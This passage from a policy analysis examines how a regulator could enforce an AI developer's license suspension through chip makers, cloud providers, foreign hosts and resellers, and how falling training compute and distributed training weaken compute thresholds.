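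Commercial products fall well short of requiring chips to have a license to operate. Nvidia's software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines slows down if it cannot obtain a license, but customers can train models without that software. In August 2025, after Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, the company said its chips had no kill switches and should never have them. That December, it described optional software that could help customers monitor their chips and estimate their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, but would not require them to have a license to operate.

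No major chip maker appears to sell an AI chip that stops working without a government license. Related hardware also seems unfinished. Ansari estimated in 2026 that it would take two to three years to develop a way to prove which model a chip is running. Google would have to build any lock into its own chips, so the regulator would need to inspect the design and hold the signing key itself. Chips already in use are harder to lock, because their owners can decline to install new firmware. By the end of 2025, Meta had bought chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, and these can run without anyone's permission until they wear out.

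## Foreign data centers, resellers and small clusters

Suppose Marram rents its 40,000 chips in Norway from an American company. A US order can bind that company, because American courts can order a company under their authority to act anywhere in the world and punish it at home if it disobeys. However, courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless the text clearly says otherwise. Congress faced this problem in 2018, when Microsoft was contesting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data they control wherever they keep it. A licensing law would need to say just as explicitly that shutdown orders cover machines abroad.

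The American company may operate in Norway through a subsidiary, which is a separate company under Norwegian law. Most US sanctions do not bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The sanctions on Iran do, and the American parent can face civil penalties if its subsidiary breaks them. Congress could adopt the same rule for AI license suspensions.

A Norwegian-owned operator with no business in the United States is much harder to reach. The main leverage over it is its need for American chips. The November export rule already uses this kind of leverage for Chinese customers. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) accept that the United States could sometimes secure cooperation by threatening to withhold chips, but warn that unilateral action could lead American providers to transfer their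 overseas data centers to foreign companies. They expected data protection laws and the need to be near users to slow such transfers at first.

There is a lot of foreign and domestic capacity to move to. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents and estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the supply operating at the end of 2025. Marram's 40,000 chips would be about 0.2 percent of the world total if each were an H100. Most of the world's AI chips already have users, though, so Marram would have to find a large block that somebody was willing to give up.

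### When local law forbids obedience

In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American trailer maker, to have its French subsidiary cancel an order for trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in Paris, and the court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company so that it could deliver the trailers. A host country that depended on Marram's chatbot might find a similar way to keep the cluster running.

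The European Union's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain US sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. It would not cover an AI license suspension unless the EU added the US licensing law to the statute's list of foreign laws.

One case under the statute arose in 2018, when Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, after the United States restored sanctions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company in this position may have to prove that it had another reason for ending the contracts. It also told national courts to consider how much the company would lose by defying the United States. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States. The case suggests that a supplier with a large American business may follow a US order even when European law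 forbids it.

A host country can obstruct a suspension even if it has no blocking statute. The draft clause would protect a provider from lawsuits for complying, but a Norwegian court would not have to honor that immunity. If Marram sued there for breach of contract, the operator would need a defense under Norwegian law or the contract.

The clause should therefore require a provider to tell the regulator within six hours if local law prevents it from obeying. The provider would still have to do whatever it lawfully could, such as refusing Marram extra capacity in other countries. Excusing a provider that has tried in good faith to comply would fit American practice. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to dismiss a Swiss company's lawsuit after Swiss law stopped the company from producing documents.

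### Recognizing another country's suspension

These conflicts disappear if the host country also gives the suspension legal force. Heim and colleagues wrote that the success of their scheme "hinges on its multilateral adoption", because AI work might otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. Heim and Egan proposed starting with the UK, the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, which have many data centers. But they wanted those countries to align their customer checks, which is a smaller step than enforcing one another's suspensions.

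*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) went further, proposing an international organization that would certify whether each country's AI oversight met minimum standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. This would give Norway a reason to regulate its data centers but would not make Norway act on an American suspension of Marram.

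Aviation regulators have acted together without automatic recognition. The second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX was on March 10, 2019. China grounded the plane the next day, the EU on March 12 and the United States on March 13. The United States let the plane fly again in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Marram could similarly regain its American license and remain cut off in Norway.

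Automatic recognition would be faster, but it would spread mistakes and abuses. If allies had agreed in advance to enforce American decisions about AI developers, they might have been pressured to enforce Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic before a US court had reviewed it.

A two-step agreement would reduce that danger. Once Norway received the American regulator's written finding, it would immediately bar Marram from obtaining more chips or downloading its weights. Norwegian officials would then have three days to decide whether to shut down the cluster. In that time, Marram could perform about 4 percent of the operations needed to reach the July FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the delay would be tolerable unless the model in training was attacking other systems.

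### Resellers and the Megaspeed investigation

An operator may lease a block of chips to a reseller, which rents them to a second company, which lets an affiliate run the work. Each seller normally checks only its own customer.

The US investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, illustrates the problem. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* reports that Megaspeed has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether advanced chips had gone to China in violation of export controls. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's site. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department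 now leads a criminal investigation.

The authorities have not established a violation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and check its compliance.

On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other entities on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse by default. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's own refusal, and neither step switched off the processors Megaspeed already had.

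Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in other companies' data centers. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. A partner can comply with the limit only if it knows which customers are Chinese, and it may not know if it sells through a reseller.

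Cooperation between governments was also poor. Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. An agreement to recognize license suspensions would depend on governments sharing evidence much faster.

An inspector who visits a data center can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. This could show whether someone has moved the chips to another country, but not who was logging in to them from abroad. A regulator looking for Marram's hidden capacity would need to know who was logging in, because the chips could still be at the location listed in the records.

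Customer checks can reveal a company's name, its declared owners, who pays its bills and how much compute it buys. They work best against subsidiaries and shell companies, and are much weaker if an independent company with its own owners and bank account runs Marram's work under contract. Heim and Egan suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that compares two lists and reveals only the entries they share. Two providers could then find customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their customer lists. But the method finds only matching names, so it would miss a developer that used a different name with each provider.

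Large purchases are harder to explain away. At $2 per chip per hour, Marram's cluster costs about $700 million a year. An operator has good reason to ask how a young company with no products can pay that much, and whose money it is.

A licensing law could also require resellers above a certain size to identify their largest customers. Resellers would probably object to giving those names to the operator, which might try to take the customers for itself, but they could report them to the regulator instead. The regulator could then connect the names across the whole chain. A reseller outside the United States would have to comply only if its own government imposed the same duty or its suppliers made it a condition of sale.

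### Running a model on a few dozen chips

Training is a much larger job than running the finished model. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By contrast, a November 2026 post on Willison's blog describes using Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, on a laptop. Stored at half a byte each, the model's 27 billion weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory.

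The difference comes from how many times the computer has to use each weight. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Standard approximations for a model that uses all its weights on every token are:

Training operations = 6 × weights × tokens in the training data

Running operations = 2 × weights × tokens processed

Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. Producing one token with the finished model takes 2 × 10¹² operations, so a company would have to generate about 50 trillion tokens to use as much compute as the training run.

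A training run also has to finish before the model is out of date. Heim and Egan calculate that performing 10²⁶ operations in 60 days requires at least 48,000 H100 chips in one cluster, but one copy of the finished model can run on 32 of these chips.

If each of those 32 chips averages 10¹⁴ operations per second on this work, together they produce about 1,600 tokens a second, or 138 million a day. That would serve almost 14,000 people using 10,000 tokens a day each. An AI agent that works all day might use 10 million, so the same chips would support 13 agents. The table applies these assumptions to larger numbers of users.

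| Activity | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| Perform 10²⁶ training operations in 60 days | 48,000 |
| Serve 10 million people at 10,000 tokens a day | About 23,000 |
| Run 1,000 agents at 10 million tokens a day | About 2,300 |
| Run one copy for internal use | 32 |

Actual hardware requirements vary considerably. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces computation but not the memory needed to store all the weights. A public service also needs spare chips for busy hours.

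Premise 1, that a frontier developer cannot work without large amounts of compute, therefore holds for large training runs and mass-market products. A regulator that cut off most of Marram's suppliers could stop both. The premise does not hold for small-scale internal use. The draft clause requires an identity check above 12,000,000 TPP, and the 32 H100s needed to run one copy of Marram's model have about 4 percent of that. A provider could rent Marram enough chips for 23 copies before the check applied. Congress could lower the threshold, but then providers would have to check large numbers of universities, hospitals and small companies.

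How much this matters depends on why the regulator suspended internal use. If it feared that thousands of agents would design a more powerful successor, cutting Marram from 1,000 agents to 13 would remove most of the danger. If it feared that one employee would use the model to help make a biological weapon, a single copy might be enough, and the regulator would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and penalties for the developer.

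### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release their model weights to the public. If a regulator later suspended such a developer's license, it could order hosted services to stop selling the model and ask websites to remove the weights. People who had already downloaded the weights could keep running the model on their own machines, which may have no cloud operator.

A developer can lose control of its weights even if it never releases them publicly. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta could ask websites to take them down, but it could not recall every copy.

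A suspension can still stop the developer from training and releasing a new version. The old version could have been stopped effectively only before its release, when a law like the MONITOR Act would require approval. Cloud providers could refuse to run a banned open model for large numbers of customers, but they would have trouble recognizing it on rented machines.

### Training across separate sites

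A suspension order has to cover every data center a developer is using for a training run, because the developer may be able to continue at any that stay open. Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers in 2023, and OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked large AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta through a dedicated network. These companies use very fast connections and control or closely coordinate all their sites, so a regulator can find out who operates them.

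If training could run over slower connections, a developer could combine less conspicuous sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange results after every step. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every exchange moves two terabytes, so if a step takes one second, each connection must carry about 16,000 gigabits per second. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each group work alone for many steps between exchanges. In its main experiments, eight groups communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced an equally good model. The same reduction here would lower the required speed to 32 gigabits per second, which large companies can readily buy.

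Those experiments used models with at most a few hundred million weights. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations by the formula above. That is about 1/1,700 of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the run does not show that a suspended developer could assemble a frontier training run from scattered small clusters.

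Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work is generating answers, which separate machines can do on their own. It can also make a large difference to the finished model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, although their initial training produced almost identical results. A developer with a good model could keep improving it through reinforcement learning.

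Both methods make it more important to count a developer's compute across all its suppliers. An export-style test of whether two data centers operate as a unified whole could miss sites that exchange results only occasionally.

### What a fixed threshold misses over time

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. The July FRONTIER Act would not cover these models because it applies only to models above that figure.

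Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 benchmark results into one capability score per model and related it to training compute:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here C is the model's capability, F is the number of training operations, k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises over a year, developers can reach the same C with less compute, by a factor of e^(change in b ÷ k). With the central figures of 0.297 for the yearly change in b and 0.168 for k, this factor is about 6.

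The next table assumes that a capability takes exactly 10²⁶ operations today and that this number falls sixfold each year. The third row shows how much of Anthropic's end-of-2025 compute suppliers would have to cut off to prevent such a training run during a 45-day order. The last row covers a customer just below the draft clause's threshold for identity checks.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
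|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for the same capability | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| H100s needed to perform them in 45 days | 64,000 | 10,700 | 1,800 |
| Coverage needed to prevent it | 94.6% | 99.1% | 99.85% |
| Time needed by a customer below the identity threshold | 10.6 years | 21 months | 3.5 months |

After two years, a developer could use just under 10²⁶ operations to build a model as capable as one that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ today. The law would not require a license for that model, so there would be no license to suspend.

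These figures could be far off. The yearly reduction ranged from none to 50-fold, depending on which family of models Ho and colleagues used to estimate k. At 50-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 4 × 10²² in two years, less than INTELLECT-1 used. The model also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, but the data were not sufficient to test this.

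Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report of remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, the lower threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress. Congress could let the regulator lower the threshold every year, or require a license based on what a model can do. Kaplan favors capability tests and outside evaluators over any single measure. But compute providers cannot run such tests on a customer's private model, so their duties would still need a threshold they could check using billing records.

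The disclosure also prompted a debate about whether monitoring large clusters can still work. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. If frontier models need less compute than expected, the clusters such an agreement leaves unmonitored become dangerous sooner. Vladimir_Nesov replied that Kaplan had described most Claude models, so the strongest might have used more compute. Nesov guessed that matching Fable 5 with better algorithms could still take about 10²⁶ operations.

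### Why leading developers still need huge clusters

Cheaper training has not made frontier developers spend less on compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 per H100 per hour, that quarter's spending would pay for roughly 70 training runs of 10²⁶ operations, so much of the money must go to other work, such as serving customers and running experiments.

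Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiments limit the pace of research because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. One formula he uses makes progress in AI software proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a regulator cut a developer's research compute by 90 percent and its labor stayed the same, progress would fall to about 35 percent of its former rate. A 99 percent cut would reduce it to 13 percent. The loss would be greater at a company where AI does much of the research, because AI labor also runs on chips. If both labor and compute fell by 90 percent, so would progress. These estimates may not hold for cuts this extreme, but they suggest that a developer could keep its best model and still fall behind its competitors within months.

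Suppliers have real power over a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, but less over one that only wants to use or modestly improve a model it already has. Falling training costs will also let more companies reach today's capabilities with clusters too small for any regulator to notice.
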